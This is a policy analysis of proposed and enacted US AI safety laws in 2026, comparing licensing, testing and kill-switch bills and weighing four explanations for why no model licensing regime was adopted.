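Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system for models. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the government would license the organisations that check AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The companies would not need a licence, but the commerce secretary could suspend their work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

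The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, for example when testers cannot tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The developer would need approval before releasing that model under the MONITOR Act, whereas under the original FRONTIER Act the secretary would have needed grounds to believe a catastrophe was imminent, which uncertain test results would rarely provide.

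The SAFE AI Act would require models to be tested before companies used them internally. Neither a release licence nor the EU's power to withdraw a product is well suited to this. The Act would also let the government limit how quickly a developer's models gained capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues had discussed a similar idea, forbidding large jumps in training computation. But most of the bill's measures would begin only 18 months after it became law, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest problem.

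As introduced, the Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, although Rep. Ted Lieu and his co-sponsor presented the bill partly as a response to it. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released.

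Representative Pramila Jayapal also used banking as a model. She proposed requiring AI companies to hold a public charter, renewed every ten years, with Congress itself approving companies worth $1 billion or more. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that her framework does not define an "AI company", and she had not introduced it as a bill.

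### Four explanations for the missing licence

The most direct evidence is for industry opposition. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says that in May 2026 Trump postponed signing a broader version of his June order, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The final order gave the government 30 days with each model, down from a reported 90 in earlier drafts, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

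But Representative Sam Liccardo said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. States adopted roughly these measures. Some companies had also asked for stricter ones, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in 2023. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent safety testing with government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

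Support from companies can also make a proposal less attractive. Hawley had proposed licences in 2023. By September 2026 he was saying "no" to companies writing their own regulations and wanted to make companies liable for harm caused by recklessly designed AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He had not necessarily given up on testing, but liability does not require anyone to decide beforehand whether a model is safe.

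A second explanation is the lack of good tests. The enacted laws mostly set general principles, as Schuett and colleagues had advised as a first step. A legislature can require a company to publish a plan or run evaluations without deciding what result is good enough, but a licence needs a pass mark. Newsom also wrote in his veto message that regulation should rest on empirical evidence about AI systems. But most of this explanation is inferred from the laws' design, and the Commerce Department demanded a licence in June 2026 without waiting for agreed tests.

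Competition with China is the explanation politicians give most openly. The Trump administration used it in December 2025 to justify an order against state AI laws, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Trump also withdrew the earlier version of the June order amid concerns about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. But competition can also justify more control. The one licence the government required was meant to keep American models away from foreigners.

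The change of administration clearly explains why Biden's reporting duty ended, but it explains the lack of a licence less well. Biden's order did not include one, and Congress did not create one in the 16 months between the senators' framework and Trump's return to office. Newsom and Hochul are both Democrats. Evidence of a dangerous capability also changed policy without a change of government. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the Trump administration became more willing to intervene in 2026, after models such as Claude Mythos proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws without human help.

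The first two explanations for why licensing failed in legislatures are probably the strongest, but they are hard to separate. The measures that need no agreed pass mark are also the easiest for large companies to accept, so either explanation would predict much the same laws.

Stronger AI rules may need Republican votes to become law in the next Congress. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If everyone voted and every Democrat supported the bill, an override would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the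 Senate.
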